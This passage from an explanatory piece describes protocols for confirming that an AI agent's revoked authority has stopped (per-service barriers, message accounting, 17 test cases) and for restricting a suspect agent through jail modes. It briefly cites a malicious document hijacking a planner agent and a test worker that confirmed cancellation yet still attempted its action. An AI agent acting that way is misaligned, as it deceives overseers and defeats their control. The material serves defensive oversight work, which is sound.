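3. **Place a barrier at every service.** Each service on the list starts rejecting epoch 7 at the point where it makes its last authorization decision. It then issues a signed receipt for each action it accepted before the barrier and still has to account for.
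4. **Account for messages in transit.** Each message has its own ID. Some service must have accepted it, a barrier must have rejected it, or it must have passed an enforced deadline.
5. **Report the result.** The answer is "stopped", "not stopped" or "unknown".

Suppose the release service installs its barrier at 17:00:08. If the queued request arrives at 17:00:05, the service accepts it and later issues a receipt. If it arrives at 17:00:12, the service rejects it. The service decides by the order of entries in its own log, so its clock doesn't have to agree with the ledger's.

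Step 4 is necessary because, while a message is in transit, the queue can correctly report that it is empty and the release service that nothing has arrived. The protocol compares message IDs rather than counts because the totals still match if one message disappears and another arrives twice.

The result is "not stopped" if there is evidence of remaining work, such as an unfinished task or an action accepted after a barrier. It is "unknown" if there is no such evidence but some information is missing. Neither result changes to "stopped" without new evidence, no matter how much time passes. Work that Bob has authorized independently can continue if it no longer uses Alice's authority.

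With this protocol, the delay lasts until the slowest service installs its barrier. If a service is unreachable, the delay has no upper limit, but the administrator can see that the answer is still "unknown".

Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol never wrongly reports "stopped" if the list of services is complete, every protected action passes through one of them, and the services enforce their barriers and report accurately. If an outside service provides no way to block old authority or check what remains, the protocol must keep reporting "unknown", because a service with a late action pending can look exactly like one without. Since the protocol is new, administrators should probably expect that result for many outside services.

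### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases, and all 17 produced the outcome they had registered. The most useful ones compare what happens to an action that a worker program has already scheduled. In the first three rows of this table, the worker confirmed the cancellation and then tried to carry out the action anyway:

| Steps taken | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | 2 | Accepted both times |
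| Cancel the task and retire the epoch | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancel, retire the epoch and install a barrier | 2 | Rejected both times |
| Install a barrier, then restart the ledger | 1 | Rejected |
| Install a barrier while another process holds old data | 1 | Rejected |

The first three rows differ only in the steps taken, so they show that the barrier stopped the late action and that retiring the epoch alone did not. Among the other cases, two with missing evidence correctly returned "unknown", and two with unfinished work or a message in transit returned "not stopped".

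A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. It also rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had falsified, even though they had recalculated the hashes to make the records look consistent.

The tests involved no outside provider. The worker was a real process, but it only wrote harmless entries to a local file, and names such as MCP and A2A stood for types of service. The results show that the prototype follows its own rules, but not whether a real queue or payment company can install the barriers or how long that would take.

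### Restricting an agent before revoking its credential

Sometimes a company has a reason to worry about an agent but not enough evidence to revoke its authority. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose a model that restricts what the agent can use in the meantime. The delegation and the credential stay valid, but the agent's usable permissions may shrink:

```
usable permissions = delegated permissions
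                     ∩ permissions allowed in the current mode
                     ∩ permissions allowed by current policy
```

The intersection means that a security event can never give an agent more authority than its delegation did. The modes are normal, restricted and jail. In jail mode, an agent might be able to read approved diagnostic files but not write, publish or delegate.

The mode applies to a branch of the delegation chain, so an agent's permissions can depend on the state of other agents as well as its own. If a malicious document takes over Alice's planner, the coding agent below it may lose write access even though nothing is wrong with the coding agent. A problem can also affect agents higher up. If the reader agent opens a malicious document, the planner may be restricted in work that depends on the reader agent's branch, while its other jobs continue.

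Khan and Syed work through several cases by hand. Adapted to a coding agent that may read and write, they are:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| All agents are in a normal state | Reading and writing allowed |
| The planner's security has deteriorated | Reading allowed, writing denied |
| The planner's status is missing or out of date | Writing denied |
| The coding agent has read untrusted text, and policy puts its branch in jail mode | Writing denied on that branch only |
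| An unrelated agent has a problem | No change |
| The agent tries to write outside its delegation | Denied in every state |

The first three results assume a policy in which the planner's condition matters for writing but not for reading. Someone has to define such rules for each kind of action. If the rules are too broad, one false alarm could stop a lot of legitimate work, and if they are too narrow, a compromised planner could still direct the coding agent.

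Restricting an agent in this way can be faster than revocation because nobody has to find and cancel its tokens, and the company can lift the restriction if the alarm was false. But the enforcement point needs current information on every request, so the model has the same availability problem as a live check. The model also depends on a separate monitor to detect a problem with the agent, and Khan and Syed give no limit on how long detection might take. CAEP's event for a change in risk level could carry the monitor's warning between companies.

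The model has not been tested in running software. Jail mode limits only requests that pass through the enforcement point, so confining the agent's process requires a separate sandbox.

### What revocation cannot undo

Revocation stops an agent from using its authority in future but does not undo what the agent has already done. If the coding agent wrote a faulty fix at 10:44, the fix stays in the repository after Alice withdraws the delegation. Somebody has to repair it under separate authority, because the coding agent can no longer write to the repository. An agent may also lose access halfway through a job, for example after changing the code that calculates invoice totals but before changing the code that prints them.

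Zhu and Wang therefore treat repairs as a separate task that needs its own authorization. Some actions can't be fully repaired. A company can send a correction after a mistaken email, but it can't make the recipient forget the first message.

Revocation also can't take back data that an agent has already read. Copies may remain in the planner's memory or on the translator company's servers, and Alice can only ask for them to be deleted. If the document contained passwords or keys, Alice's company has to replace them, as Cloudflare did after the Drift theft.
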